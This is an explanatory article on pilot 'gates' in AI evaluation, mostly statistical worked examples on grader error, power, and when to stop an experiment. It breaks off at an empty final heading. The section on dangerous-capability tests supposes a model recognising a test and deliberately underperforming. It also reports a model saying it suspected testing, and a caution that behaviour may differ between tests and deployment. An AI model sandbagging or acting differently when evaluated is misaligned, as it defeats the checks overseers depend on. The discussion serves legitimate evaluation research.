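# Go/no-go gates in AI evaluation: when a failed pilot should stop the main experiment

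## What a gate is and what it protects against

A go/no-go gate in AI evaluation is a check that determines whether researchers run the next stage of a study, based on a pass mark they fix in advance. The first stage is the pilot, a small, inexpensive run that tests the study's design rather than its hypothesis. The main run, called the confirmatory experiment, then tests the hypothesis using a design and analysis that the researchers settled beforehand. A hard stop is a gate that nobody may override. If the study fails it, the next stage cannot run as designed.

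The practice assumes that an evaluation is an experiment, but many published evaluations are not treated as one. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, complains that developers report the highest number in bold and rarely test whether its lead over the runner-up could be due to chance. *evalci* (2026), a paper on a statistics library for such comparisons, re-analysed one public ranking of models and found that a third of the gaps between neighbouring ranks were not statistically significant.

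Suppose a laboratory has fine-tuned one language model in two ways (trained it further on a narrower set of data). It wants to know whether version A or version B is better at agent tasks, in which a model works through many steps with tools such as a browser or a code editor. In the main run, both versions, or arms, will attempt 400 tasks, and paid human graders, the main expense, will judge every result. Before hiring graders for the full set, the laboratory runs a pilot of 20 tasks.

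### How the main run could come back empty

Suppose the main run returns "no difference". One possible reason is that the graders accept wrong answers. Say that A really solves 50% of the tasks and B 40%, and that the graders pass all correct work but also 60% of the failures, perhaps because the agents write confident summaries of jobs they never finished. A then scores 80% and B 76%, so a real gap of ten points has shrunk to four. Crayton (2026), in *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer*, gives the general formula. If $p$ is an arm's true rate, $\alpha$ the share of failures that the scorer wrongly accepts and $\beta$ the share of successes that it wrongly rejects, the measured rate is

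$$\tilde{p} = (1-\beta)\,p + \alpha\,(1-p).$$

With the same $\alpha$ and $\beta$ in both arms, the measured gap equals the true gap multiplied by $(1-\alpha-\beta)$, a factor of 0.4 here. Unequal error rates are worse because they can reverse the ranking. If the graders pass 60% of A's failures and 70% of B's, B scores 82% and ranks above A, even though A is the better model.

Crayton's single-author preprint also includes a real case, in which six models answered questions about films, cities and scientists that do not exist. The automatic scorer did well on the usual pooled measure (an F1 of 0.916, where 1 is perfect), but it wrongly flagged between 2.6% and 33.3% of acceptable replies, depending on the prompt. That range is uncertain because there were only 48 replies per prompt. On 300 matched cases, one difference between prompts was 9.3 points using the scorer's labels. When a second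 language model relabelled the same replies, the difference was 2.3 points, with an interval that included zero. No human labelled these replies, so the case is better evidence that the scorers disagree than that either was right.

The tasks could also be too easy. If A solves 98% and B 97%, even a perfect model would beat B by only three points, so only harder tasks would show how the two versions differ.

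A and B could also give nearly the same outputs. A loading error may have put the same weights behind both names, in which case the graders are judging one model twice. Or the two training sets may have overlapped so much that the models barely diverged. That would be a finding about the training recipes, but the pilot is already evidence for it, and the remaining 380 tasks would cost a lot and add little.

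All of these cases lack what drug trials call assay sensitivity. The US Food and Drug Administration's guidance *E 10 Choice of Control Group and Related Issues in Clinical Trials* (2001) defines this as a trial's ability to distinguish an effective treatment from a less effective or ineffective one. Several things weaken it, including misclassified outcomes, patients who would have improved anyway and so have no room to improve further, and patients who do not take the drug. These correspond fairly closely to the laboratory's lenient graders, easy tasks and identical models. Under the guidance, a trial that finds a difference has demonstrated its sensitivity, but a trial that finds none generally has not. Finding a difference is less reliable evidence of sensitivity for language models, because unequal scoring errors like those in Crayton's formula can produce a difference where none exists.

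### True nulls, underpowered nulls and undecidable results

Scores vary by chance, so another 400 tasks would give slightly different numbers. The false-positive rate is the probability of finding a difference when none exists, and researchers usually set it at 5%. Power is the probability of detecting a difference of a stated size when it exists, and researchers usually aim for 80%. A confidence interval is the range of differences compatible with the data. If the experiment were repeated 100 times, about 95 of the resulting 95% intervals would contain the true difference.

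The smallest effect of interest is the smallest difference that would change anyone's decision. Researchers set it from knowledge of the subject rather than from statistics. *Making 'null effects' informative* cites 9 mm for patients rating lower back pain on a 100 mm scale, the change at which they say they feel slightly better rather than the same. In this example, the laboratory's figure is ten points.

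Can 400 tasks detect ten points? Miller supplies the formula. With a false-positive rate of 5% and power of 80%, the smallest detectable difference between two models on the same questions is

$$\delta \approx 2.8\,\sqrt{\frac{\omega^2 + \sigma_A^2/K + \sigma_B^2/K}{n}},$$

where $n$ is the number of questions, $\omega^2$ the variance across questions of the true difference between the models, $\sigma_A^2$ and $\sigma_B^2$ the luck in a single answer from each, and $K$ the number of attempts per question. In Miller's worked example, which sets the luck terms to zero and $\omega^2$ to 1/9, detecting three points takes about 969 questions. (The conditions Miller states for $\omega^2$ actually give 1/12, and so about 730 questions, but the order of magnitude stands.)

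The luck terms are harder to remove for agents. With Miller's illustrative value of 1/6 for each model and one attempt per task, the smallest difference detectable with 400 tasks is about nine points, which is just enough for the laboratory. With 20 tasks it is about 40 points, so the pilot should not be used to decide which version is better. Real studies have similar limits. *Capable but Careless* (2026), a preprint on computer-use agents that leak private information, could detect differences of 11.7 points with 117 cases and 17.2 points with 50.

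A "no difference" result from the main run can then mean several things. One is a true null, where the difference is zero or too small to matter and the experiment could have detected a larger one. A non-significant test does not establish a true null. *Beyond “Non-Significant” Results* (Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner, 2026) recommends equivalence testing, which *Equivalence Tests* (Lakens, 2017) set out earlier for psychologists. The researcher sets bounds around zero, here plus and minus ten points, and claims practical equivalence only if the whole 90% confidence interval lies inside them. If the interval extends past either bound, the data are inconclusive.

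A null result is underpowered when the instrument works but there are too few cases to detect the effect reliably. *Memory Canonicalization* (2026), a preprint on how stored memories drift when different models use them, reports a difference of about 0.009 on its main measure in a pilot with 172 cases. By its own rough calculation, the pilot could reliably detect only differences of 0.033 or more, and would have needed 10 to 15 times as many cases to detect an effect of the observed size. *JudgeSense* (2026), a benchmark that measures how much language-model graders change their verdicts when the prompt changes, applies the same reasoning to each of its 87 readable estimates and labels 36 of them "uninformative rather than null".

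An undecidable result is one that is about as likely if the hypothesis is true as if it is false. For simplicity, the figures here treat the two scores as independent. With good graders and a real ten-point gap, the main run has a power of about 82%. It would show no difference 18% of the time if the gap is real and 95% of the time if there is none. That result is about five times as likely without a gap, so it is decent evidence that there isn't one. With the graders who pass 60% of failures in both arms, power drops to about 28%. The run would then show no difference 72% of the time with the gap and 95% of the time without it, a ratio of only 1.3, which is weak evidence. If both names point to the same weights, the result is equally likely whether or not the hypothesis is true.

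By this definition a badly underpowered null is undecidable too, but the cases have different remedies. Adding tasks fixes low power. It would even fix the problem of lenient graders, provided that they err equally in both arms, though this would take more than four times the original number of tasks. If the errors are unequal, a larger sample only narrows the interval around the wrong number. And if both arms ran the same model, no amount of grading can measure a difference between two models. A pilot should catch these last two failures before the laboratory pays for the main run.

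### The checks, in order

The first property to check is *environment validity*, which means that a score in the test environment (its tasks, tools and graders) reflects the behaviour the researchers want to measure. To check it, the laboratory needs positive controls, which are cases with a known answer. For example, it can mix finished jobs that it knows to be right or wrong into the graders' ordinary work. Henderson and Chambers (2022), in *Ten simple rules for writing a Registered Report*, call such tests outcome-neutral checks. They show that a study can answer its question, so that nobody can blame a negative result on a failed manipulation.

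*Headroom* is the distance between the baseline score and the best or worst score the test can register. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (Vaccaro, 2026) gives sample rules under which researchers lengthen the model's context if pilot accuracy is below 20% and switch to harder items from a reserve set if it is above 90%. The laboratory is looking for an effect of ten points, so a baseline of 90% would leave no margin above an improvement of that size.

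*Distinctness* is how much more the arms' outputs differ from each other than repeated runs of one arm do. The laboratory runs A twice and B once on the same tasks, then compares the difference between A and B with the difference between the two runs of A. Distinctness does not measure which version is better.

Validity has to come first because the other two checks are unreliable if the environment scores wrongly. If graders reject half of all correct work, a true score of 96% becomes 48%, and a test with almost no headroom appears to have plenty. If the browser tool is down, both versions may return the same error message even if the models differ. Headroom comes before distinctness because two quite different models give the same right answer on very easy tasks. The order also runs roughly from least to most work. Checking validity on known cases needs no comparison, headroom needs one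 arm, and distinctness needs both arms with repeats. After any repair to the grader, the laboratory has to repeat the later checks.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026), a preprint, gives reason to doubt that a laboratory can skip the gate and correct for grader error afterwards. On a set of biology questions, the language models acting as judges barely separated right answers from wrong ones for one of the two models being compared. The true difference between the two models was 4.8 points, but the raw scores and one standard correction both gave the wrong sign, with confidence intervals that excluded zero. A variant of the correction gave intervals too wide to use.

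The same sequence appears outside AI. *Testing the limits of past-adapted explanations by post-endpoint randomisation* (2026), a preprint on brain recordings, proposes qualifying the hardware and the analysis on synthetic signals, then running a non-confirmatory pilot, and then running the locked test. *The Axiom of Consent* (2026), a preprint on coordination among several agents, instead begins by checking whether the treatment was delivered as intended. It can start there because the check uses simulated draws and no scores. The laboratory could do a similar check by comparing the two weight files before running any task, which is sensible but does not replace comparing outputs.

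### What the pilot may decide

*Signed but Not Safe* (2026), a preprint on language-model agents that hand work to one another, uses this kind of gate. The researchers compute no effect estimates from the pilot. One condition for passing is that at most 10% of final answers overall, and at most 25% in any arm, break the required format. If the pilot fails, the study stops and the researchers must write a new version of their preregistration, the hypotheses, methods and analysis they commit to before collecting data.

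*Pre-registered tests of solid-state-physics-inspired LLM compression* (2026), also a preprint, uses the same word for something different. Its pilots pass only if the headline effect exceeds the baseline noise by three standard deviations across at least three random seeds. That may be a reasonable way to screen many ideas, but it is a small test of the hypothesis and doesn't establish whether the design could have detected the effect. If the laboratory continued only when A beat B on 20 tasks, its decision would depend mostly on luck.

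Pass marks need to be set in advance because AI experiments are easy to repeat. Vaccaro simulated 2,430 versions of one experiment on anchoring (the pull of an arbitrary number on later estimates), and the results ran from strongly negative to strongly positive. A researcher whose pilot fails a check can likewise adjust the prompts until it passes. *Reviewing Beyond the Change* (2026), a preprint on reviews of code changes, guards against this with a lock, which is the last check in the gate on its pilot of 60 code repositories. The lock records digital fingerprints of the instrument and analysis files, and later stages will not run if any of those files has changed. The study was still not blind, because the team had seen estimates from an earlier round before freezing the plan. The team also never registered the plan publicly.

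The plan can also include how results will be interpreted. *The Evaluation Protocol Determines the Result* (2026), a preprint that reproduces an earlier model's results, required a written statement before each launch of which conclusions each possible outcome would and would not support. One prediction proved wrong, and because it had been recorded, it could not be reinterpreted afterwards.

A gate can stop a study that would have been informative (a false stop) or pass one that cannot be (a false pass). Both errors are real possibilities with 20 tasks, and how strict the gate should be depends on how much harm each would do.

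### Gates on releasing a model

Developers also use the word "gate" for the decision whether to release a model. A release gate sets a pass mark for the model, such as a score on a test of dangerous capabilities, whereas a gate on an experiment sets a pass mark for the test itself. If the laboratory's graders fail their check, that failure is not evidence about the quality of A or B. The FDA guidance similarly separates what trials of each design can demonstrate from what regulators require, and covers only the first.

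When developers hope to find "no difference", for instance that a new version of a model is no more dangerous than the old one, a test too insensitive to detect a difference will give them the result they want. FDA describes this hazard in non-inferiority trials, which try to show that a new drug is not worse than an established one by more than a set margin. Without assay sensitivity, the ability to tell an effective drug from a less effective or ineffective one, such a trial can make an ineffective drug look acceptable, and its sponsors have less incentive to remove errors that blur differences. A developer who counts an inconclusive safety result as a pass makes the same mistake. A failed pilot is a reason not to run the experiment as designed, but it doesn't answer the safety question, so the developer needs a separate rule for a model that nobody has yet tested informatively.

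## When stopping is worth more than continuing

An experiment is worth paying for only if its result could change a decision. If the laboratory would choose version A whatever the graders reported, it has no reason to hire them. Decision theorists put a number on this with the expected value of sample information (EVSI), which Howard Raiffa and Robert Schlaifer popularised in the 1960s. Write $d$ for a decision, $\theta$ for the unknown facts that determine how well it turns out, $U$ for the payoff and $x$ for the data. Then

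$$\text{EVSI} = E_x\Big[\max_d E[U(d,\theta)\mid x]\Big] - \max_d E[U(d,\theta)].$$

The left-hand term is the average payoff if the laboratory sees the data before choosing, and the right-hand term is the payoff if it chooses now. EVSI is never negative, because the laboratory can always ignore the data, but it can easily be smaller than the cost of the experiment. *A Pragmatic Bayesian Adaptive Trial Design Based on the Value of Information* therefore describes a method for clinical trials in which researchers keep collecting data only while the expected gain exceeds the cost. *Some Bayesian Perspectives on Clinical Trials* (2026), a preprint, connects this to the familiar practice of ending trials early when success has become unlikely, because the remaining data probably won't change the decision.

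An undecidable result has a likelihood ratio close to 1. That ratio is the last term in Bayes' rule, which updates the odds on a hypothesis $H$:

$$\frac{P(H\mid x)}{P(\text{not }H\mid x)} = \frac{P(H)}{P(\text{not }H)}\times\frac{P(x\mid H)}{P(x\mid \text{not }H)}.$$

Suppose the laboratory starts with a 50% probability that A and B do not differ. A "no difference" result from good graders, with its likelihood ratio of about five, raises that probability to over 80%. The same result from the lenient graders raises it only to 57%, which would change the decision only if the laboratory was already close to indifferent. If both names point to the same weights, the probability stays at 50% even after the laboratory has paid for the whole main run.

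Lenient grading adds noise to an experiment's results. David Blackwell proved in 1951 that no decision-maker gains from replacing an experiment with a version that has noise added to its results, so at equal cost the laboratory should always prefer accurate graders to lenient ones.

One can also score information without considering who will use it. *Designing Informative Actions* (2026), a preprint, scores experiments designed by AI research agents on how much uncertainty they should remove per unit of cost, and gives no points to designs that exceed the budget. That works for a benchmark, but two equally informative designs with the same cost get the same score even if a decision depends on only one of them.

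### The laboratory's pilot in figures

Set the cost of the main run at 100. Suppose that a decisive answer is worth 250 to the laboratory, whether it favours A, favours B or reliably shows no difference, and that an undecidable result is worth nothing. A sound design, meaning one with a valid environment, enough headroom and distinct arms, produces a decisive answer with probability 0.8. An unsound one does so with probability 0.05. (All of these figures are illustrative.) If $q$ is the probability that the design is sound, running the experiment is worth

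$$250\,[0.8q + 0.05(1-q)] - 100 = 187.5q - 87.5.$$

The main run's expected value is positive only if $q$ exceeds about 0.47. The laboratory starts with $q = 0.6$, which gives an expected value of 25, so the main run looks worth doing without any pilot.

Now add a pilot that costs 5. A sound design passes it with probability 0.9 and an unsound one with probability 0.2, rates that depend largely on the size of the pilot. The pilot fails 38% of the time, and after a failure

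$$P(\text{sound}\mid\text{fail}) = \frac{0.6\times0.1}{0.6\times0.1+0.4\times0.8} \approx 0.16.$$

After a failed pilot, continuing loses about 58 on average. After a pass, the probability of soundness rises to 0.87 and the main run is worth about 76. The pilot passes 62% of the time, so the programme is worth $0.62\times76-5$, or about 42, with the gate and 25 without it.

The gain of 17 has three parts. Let $a$ and $b$ be the pass rates of sound and unsound designs, $G$ the expected profit from running a sound design (here 100), $L$ the expected loss from running an unsound one (87.5) and $c$ the cost of the pilot. Provided that the laboratory would otherwise have gone ahead, the gate adds

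$$(1-q)(1-b)L - q(1-a)G - c = 28 - 6 - 5 = 17.$$

The gate saves 28 by preventing pointless runs, loses 6 to false stops and costs 5 to operate. An error-free pilot would save 35, so the laboratory should never pay more than that for a pilot.

This calculation treats a failed pilot as the end of the study, which is too pessimistic. The laboratory might be able to spend 20 on repairs that restore the original 0.6 chance of soundness, and then repeat the pilot. Each failure would then lead to a second attempt worth 22, and the whole plan would be worth about 50.

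### When a gate is not worth having

The answer depends heavily on what the main run costs. The table changes that figure and leaves everything else alone.

| Cost of the main run | Value without the gate | Value with the gate |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 105 | 92 |
| 55 | 70 | 70 |
| 100 | 25 | 42 |
| 150 | −25 | 11 |

If the main run costs less than about 42, the laboratory should continue even after a failed pilot, so the pilot cannot change the decision and the 5 spent on it is wasted. Between 42 and 55, a failure would justify stopping, but the expected saving is less than the cost of the pilot. Above 125, the study is worthwhile only with a gate, and only up to about 168.

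With the cost of the main run back at 100, the gate is not worth using if the pilot costs more than 22, or if the laboratory is already more than about 81% sure that the design is sound. If it is less than about 21% sure, even the pilot is not worth running, and the laboratory should redesign the study first. The gate is also not worth using if a decisive answer is worth more than about 516, because false stops then lose too much value.

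The value of an answer is the hardest of these figures to estimate. *Bayesian design and analysis of external pilot trials for complex interventions* (2019) approaches it by comparing three mistakes that can follow a pilot: running an infeasible trial, discarding a promising treatment and making unnecessary changes. Planners compare the certainty of one mistake with a gamble, and adjust the odds until they have no preference. Their answers show how bad they consider each mistake relative to the others. A planner in the laboratory who would accept ten unsound runs to save one sound study implicitly values the answer at about 850, and on these figures should skip the gate.

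Having no gate is equivalent to having one that passes everything. Wilson, Hall and colleagues (2025), in *Optimising error rates in programmes of pilot and definitive trials*, argue that this is rarely the best choice in medicine. They reworked the plan for OK-Diabetes, a pilot trial of supported self-management for adults with learning disabilities and type 2 diabetes, choosing the sizes and pass marks of the pilot and the main trial together. Their best programme had 41 patients per arm in the pilot and 146 in the main trial. The pilot's pass mark was lenient, allowing 39% of treatments with no effect through so that only 11% of those with the target effect were stopped. The programme's advantage over one with no such test was worth as much as recruiting and following up 66 participants. In their scenarios, only a risk-seeking planner did better with a single trial, but they left out set-up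 costs, which they note would make a single trial more attractive.

Their pilot tests whether the treatment works rather than whether the trial is sound. I think that suits their problem better than the laboratory's. When a treatment fails, patients stay on their existing care, so most of the benefit comes from trials of treatments that succeed. The laboratory values a reliable null result as much as a difference, and a pilot that stopped the study whenever A and B scored alike would keep it from establishing those nulls.

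### Binding the decision in advance

A hard stop is for people who have spent months building a study and want to see it run. Continuing after a failed pilot loses 58, and a perfectly rational laboratory would stop for that reason alone, without a binding rule. The 58 excludes the money and time already spent, which are gone either way but hard to ignore.

*Pulling the Plug to Stop the New Product Drain* (1997) reports controlled experiments in which senior executives showed a strong bias towards sticking with failing new products. Giving them better information did little, as did asking them to commit at launch to their own stopping rules. Committing them to a predetermined rule worked better, and bringing in a new decision-maker worked marginally better still. None of the five remedies tested removed the bias completely. Product launches are not experiments, but if the findings carry over,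 a team that sets its own pass mark for a pilot has less protection than it thinks. It would do better to have a funder or colleague set the mark, or to have an outsider judge the pilot results.

Pressure to publish adds a different problem, because the researcher and the laboratory don't benefit equally from continuing. Suppose a finished paper is worth 60 to the researcher whatever it finds. Continuing after a failed pilot then changes from a loss of 58 to a gain of 2, so the researcher can rationally want to go on. Overrides also reduce the benefit of the gate, and a team that continues after more than about three-quarters of its failed pilots would have done better to skip the pilot.

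The case for discretion is that a pass mark leaves out most of what the team learns. *A hypothesis test of feasibility for external pilot trials* (2019) proposes a strict stop/go test but describes the real decision as likely to draw on many factors beyond a few pilot estimates, including qualitative findings. The laboratory might read the transcripts and see that a single browser outage caused every failure. The 0.16 is an average over all failed pilots, so it would be too low for this one.

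In the worked example, false stops lose 6 in total, so an infallible judge would gain 6 by rescuing every sound design. Letting every unsound design through would lose 28. Discretion therefore helps only if the judge rescues sound designs at nearly five times the rate at which they approve unsound ones. That is a demanding standard for someone who wants the study to go ahead, though it is easier to meet when answers are worth more or when most designs are sound.

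Medical pilots often have an intermediate "amber" result, which lets the team modify the study and proceed. *A hypothesis test of feasibility for external pilot trials* warns that the pilot's error rates no longer apply if the team makes changes and goes straight to the main trial. A hard stop allows the same repairs, since it forbids only the next stage as designed, but the repaired design has to pass its own pilot.

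### If runs are cheap, why not run everything?

Many AI experiments cost very little, and the first row of the table supports skipping the gate for those. If a script scores the answers, the tasks are plentiful and nobody will act on the result, the laboratory may as well run all 400 tasks.

But model calls can be expensive. In *Knowing When to Stop*, Pilditch (2026) calculates that a suite of 200 tasks with 1,000 items each and five repetitions needs a million calls per model, and notes that single tasks in some agent benchmarks cost hundreds of dollars in tokens. He proposes to stop sampling once an estimate is precise enough, which would have saved between 57% and 97% of the trials in nine validation runs. This saves money when the test is sound, but it doesn't fix a flawed test. With the lenient graders, it would stop at a precise estimate of 80% for a model that solves half the tasks.

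In the laboratory's case, the main expense is the graders. Judging 400 tasks from each of the two versions takes 800 verdicts. At half an hour each, that is 400 hours of skilled work that could have gone to another study. A drop in the price of model calls also doesn't make trials that put people in a wet laboratory cheaper.

An unsound main experiment also uses up test items that the repaired study will need. Once the team has read the failures and adjusted its prompts, the same 400 tasks are no longer a fresh test. Published tasks can end up in training data. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its model Claude Opus 4.6 reports a score of 99.79% on a 2025 mathematics competition but warns that such contamination may have inflated it.

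The most serious harm comes from readers who mistake an uninformative result for a real null. This harm can justify a gate even when the main run is free. Suppose the pilot still costs 5 and people act on findings of "no difference" from unsound runs. The gate is then worthwhile if the average damage per unsound run exceeds about 66, roughly a quarter of the value of a decisive answer.

Low cost also makes it easy to keep trying prompts and models until one seems to work, so Vaccaro wants researchers to disclose how many they tried during piloting. A team that prefers to run everything can keep much of the protection by fixing its checks in advance and agreeing not to interpret the main result if the checks fail. This saves no money, and the team has to keep to the agreement when it already has the results.

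A related objection is that a failed main run can still be informative, which is sometimes true. Hutchinson, Moyer and colleagues (2022), in *The proportion of randomized controlled trials that inform clinical practice*, found that only 26.4% of 125 trials met all four of their conditions for being informative: an important question, a good design, feasibility and reported results. But they also mention a large trial of blood-thinning treatment after stent placement that had an important effect on practice even though reviewers had judged it at high risk of bias. Their conditions are proxies, and a gate based on them would have wrongly stopped that trial.

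For this objection to hold after a failed pilot, though, the incidental lessons of the main run would have to be worth 58, more than half its cost. Most of those lessons concern the design, such as which tasks are broken or where graders disagree, and a repaired pilot would reveal them at a much lower cost. Some mistakes also become permanent once a study is under way. *International Stakeholder Guidance for Improving Informativeness of Randomized Clinical Trials* describes the wrong choice of outcome and a flawed randomisation system as virtually impossible to recover from.

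### Tests for dangerous capabilities

If the laboratory abandons its comparison of A and B, it can keep using the version it already has. A developer testing for dangerous capabilities still has to decide whether to release the model after a failed gate, and it can't infer from the failure how dangerous the model is.

Suppose the developer thinks there is a 10% chance that a model has some dangerous capability. A clean result from a test that detects the capability 90% of the time, with false alarms 5% of the time, would lower that estimate to about 1%. But if the model recognises the test and underperforms, so that the test detects the capability only 10% of the time, a clean result lowers the estimate only to 9.5%. If a pilot catches this problem and the developer never runs the test, the estimate stays at 10%, and the developer should act on that.

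Apollo Research, an outside organisation that tests models for signs of misalignment, stopped its evaluation of Claude Opus 4.6 after preliminary tests. It had received early versions on 24 and 26 January 2026, before the model's release. According to the statement Anthropic published, the tests found no egregious misalignment, but the model often said it thought it was being tested. Apollo judged that it would learn little without substantial further experiments, which would take a long time to develop, and gave no formal assessment. The statement mentions no pass mark, so this was a discretionary stop and not a gate. The statement also rightly says that the testing should not count as evidence for or against the model's alignment.

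Anthropic released the model in February, relying on its own assessment and other outside tests. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, had three working days for one of these tests. It found no sabotage of safety research but cautioned that the model might behave differently in tests than in real use. *When the Evaluator Becomes the Evaluated*, a critical post on the forum LessWrong, complains that Anthropic treated Apollo's withdrawal as a non-event. Anthropic did not hide the problem, since it published the statement under its own heading. The stronger criticism is that a developer needs to decide beforehand what it will do if an outside tester cannot reach a conclusion, because the release date is close by the time that happens.

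Waiting also has drawbacks, which depend on what happens in the meantime. The formula in *A Pragmatic Bayesian Adaptive Trial Design Based on the Value of Information* includes the benefit or harm to patients from the treatments they receive while the trial continues. Similarly, holding back a new model delays its benefits but protects the public from its risks. If the model is already in use, people are exposed to any danger for as long as the tests take. Pilditch notes that slow tests also leave less time for repairs.

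Higher stakes can make the gate either less or more worthwhile. In the worked example, if the answer is worth 1,000 units instead of 250, false stops lose so much value that the gate is no longer worthwhile. But a misread null may also do more damage when the stakes are high, and if an unsound test causes more than about 97 units of damage on average, the gate is worthwhile again. In both cases the developer still needs the answer, so the sensible response to a failed pilot is to spend more on a better test.

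If the release decision cannot wait for that test, the developer can act as though the capability were present. Anthropic faced this choice when Opus 4.6's scores on automated AI research roughly reached the level at which the company could no longer easily rule out its next risk threshold. It concluded that the model had not crossed the threshold, based on qualitative impressions and a survey in which none of 16 employees thought the model could fully replace an entry-level researcher. *Claude Opus 4.6 System Card Part 1*, another LessWrong post, objects that when a model passes every test for a property, the developer should either presume that it has the property or find better tests. Anthropic partly did the former by preparing a sabotage risk report to the standard that the higher threshold would require, so that its compliance would not depend on the survey.

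## How often a small pilot gives the wrong verdict

The worked example used a hypothetical pilot that stops 10% of sound designs and passes 20% of unsound ones. A real pilot's error rates depend on the number of tasks and the pass mark, and are easy to calculate for a simple gate. A gate is a statistical test in which a false pass corresponds to a false positive and a false stop to a missed effect. The laboratory can therefore choose both error rates before the pilot, as it does for the main run.

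### Twenty tasks and a pass mark of 18

Take the headroom check. The laboratory runs the baseline on 20 tasks and continues if it solves at most 18. If the baseline's true success rate is $p$ and the tasks are independent, the check fails only when the baseline solves 19 or 20, so

$$P(\text{pass}) = 1 - 20\,p^{19}(1-p) - p^{20}.$$

A baseline with a true rate of 95% leaves no room for the ten-point difference the laboratory is looking for, yet it passes 26% of the time. A baseline with a true rate of 80% leaves plenty of room, but it fails 7% of the time. The table shows the chance of passing for larger pilots, with the pass mark kept at 90% of tasks.

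| True success rate | 20 tasks, at most 18 solved | 50 tasks, at most 45 solved | 100 tasks, at most 90 solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 26% | 10% | 3% |
| 90% | 61% | 57% | 55% |
| 85% | 82% | 89% | 94% |
| 80% | 93% | 98% | 99.8% |

The 90% row barely changes because a baseline exactly on the pass mark has a roughly even chance of passing at any sample size. Extra tasks make the verdict more reliable only for baselines some distance from the mark. The laboratory therefore has to choose two rates, one at which it wants to stop and one at which it wants to proceed, and accept that the verdict on anything in between is unreliable.

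It could also lower the mark from at most 18 of 20 to at most 17, which would cut the false-pass rate for the 95% baseline from 26% to 8% but raise the false-stop rate for the 80% baseline from 7% to 21%. If every unsound design in the worked example has a 95% baseline and every sound one an 80% baseline, the gate is worth about 17 with the mark at 18 and 15 with the mark at 17, so the choice hardly matters. If the pilot's cost rises in proportion to its size, a 50-task pilot is worth about 18 and a 100-task pilot only 9, because the extra tasks cost more than the mistakes they prevent.

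*Determining sample size for progression criteria for pragmatic pilot RCTs* (Lewis, Bromley and colleagues, 2021) contains look-up tables that give the sample size a medical pilot needs for chosen error rates. To tell a true rate of 10% from one of 20%, with error rates of 5% and 10%, a pilot needs 109 observations and a cut-off of 17. The laboratory can read these as rates of failed tasks. To pass a 90% baseline at most 5% of the time and stop an 80% baseline at most 10% of the time, it needs 109 tasks, of which the baseline must fail at least 17 for the main experiment to go ahead.

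Running the same 20 tasks five times each is not the same as running 100 different tasks. Repeating a task averages out the luck in single answers, but if the laboratory happened to draw 20 unusually hard tasks, they stay hard on every run.

### Repeated pilots and several gates

Suppose the 95% baseline fails the check and the team, blaming an unlucky draw, tries again with 20 new tasks. If it allows itself three pilots, the chance of at least one pass is

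$$1-(1-0.26)^3 \approx 60\%.$$

Larger pilots make a false pass less likely but don't rule it out. With 100 tasks in each of the three pilots, a baseline that solves 95% of tasks still has an 8% chance of passing at least one. Pooling the three small pilots achieves the same rate with fewer tasks. If the team requires the baseline to solve at most 54 of the 60 pooled tasks, the 95% baseline passes only 8% of the time.

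A second pilot after a real repair is different from a rerun, because the repair changes the true rate. If the team switches to harder tasks and the baseline's rate falls to 80%, the new pilot should pass. But if the team rewords the prompt and the rate stays at 95%, the new pilot is another draw with a 26% chance of a false pass. Because the team can't always tell which kind of change it has made, there is good reason to report every pilot and what changed between them.

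Adding gates has the opposite effect. If a study must pass three independent gates, for validity, headroom and distinctness, and each wrongly stops 10% of sound studies, then together they stop

$$1-0.9^3 \approx 27\%.$$

To keep the total at 10%, each gate could stop only about 3.5% of sound studies. When gates share tasks, their failures will usually be somewhat correlated, which brings the total below 27%, though never below the rate of the gate that stops the most.

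Lewis and colleagues do the same calculation for trials. Three criteria with 90% power each have a joint power of 73%, and five with 80% each have 33%. They suggest giving each criterion 90–95% power. Long lists of criteria are still common. *Study protocol for a feasibility randomised controlled trial of MOVE SMART*, published in 2026 for an exercise programme, has six percentage targets and a sample size that gives at least 80% power for each. If each test had exactly 80% power and the six were independent, a trial that truly met every target would pass all six only 26% of the time.

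The extra gates also prevent few false passes when a design has a single fault, because only one gate can detect it. If the 95% baseline is the only thing wrong with the study, the headroom check passes it 26% of the time. The other two gates lower that only to 21%, and they do so by wrongly failing parts of the design that work.

### Simon's two-stage design

Cancer researchers have long had a method for calculating sample sizes and cut-offs from stated error rates. In a phase II trial, they give a new drug to a small group of patients to see whether it is active enough to justify a larger comparison. Richard Simon's two-stage design is the most widely used multi-stage design for such trials, according to *Minimax and admissible adaptive two-stage designs in phase II clinical trials* (Shan, Zhang and Jiang, 2016).

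The researchers choose a response rate $p_0$ that would make the drug uninteresting, a higher rate $p_1$ that would make it worth pursuing, and the false positive and false negative rates they will accept. They then search for four numbers, $n_1$, $r_1$, $n$ and $r$. The trial treats $n_1$ patients and stops if $r_1$ or fewer respond. Otherwise it continues to a total of $n$ patients, and the drug goes forward only if more than $r$ of them respond. *Two-stage designs optimal under the alternative hypothesis* defines both error rates over the whole procedure, so a false positive occurs only if an uninteresting drug passes both stages, and a false negative occurs if a good drug fails at either stage.

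Many sets of four numbers meet the same error limits. Simon's "optimal" design is the one that treats the fewest patients on average when the drug is uninteresting. *Modified Simon's minimax and optimal two-stage designs* gives that average as

$$EN_0 = n_1 + (1-PET_0)(n-n_1),$$

where $PET_0$ is the probability of stopping after the first stage. The "minimax" design instead has the smallest possible maximum.

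*Optimal, minimax and admissible two-stage design for phase II oncology clinical trials* gives an example that tests a 5% response rate against 25%, with a false-positive limit of 5% and a false-negative limit of 10%. The optimal design begins with nine patients and stops if none responds. Otherwise, another 21 join, and the drug goes forward if four or more of the 30 respond. A drug with a 5% response rate has a $0.95^9$, or 63%, chance of producing no response in the first nine patients, so a trial of such a drug treats about 17 patients on average. The minimax design begins with 15 patients and enrolls at most 25, but averages about 20 at the same 5% response rate.

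The optimal design's early stop can reject a good drug. A drug with a 25% response rate has a 7.5% chance of producing no response in the first nine patients, and that accounts for most of the 10% chance the design allows of missing a good drug. *Modified Simon's minimax and optimal two-stage designs* warns that this first-stage error can be undesirably high.

If a failed task counts as a response, the same numbers work as a headroom check. The laboratory runs nine tasks and stops if the baseline solves all of them. Otherwise it runs 30 in total and continues to the main experiment only if the baseline fails at least four. With a 95% baseline, the laboratory now continues about 5% of the time instead of 26%, and the pilot takes about 17 tasks on average. With a 75% baseline, it stops about 10% of the time. The design doesn't limit the error rate for an 80% baseline, which it stops 21% of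 the time. To limit that rate, the laboratory has to design the pilot for an 80% baseline from the start, which requires more tasks.

### Why a pilot should not gate on its own effect

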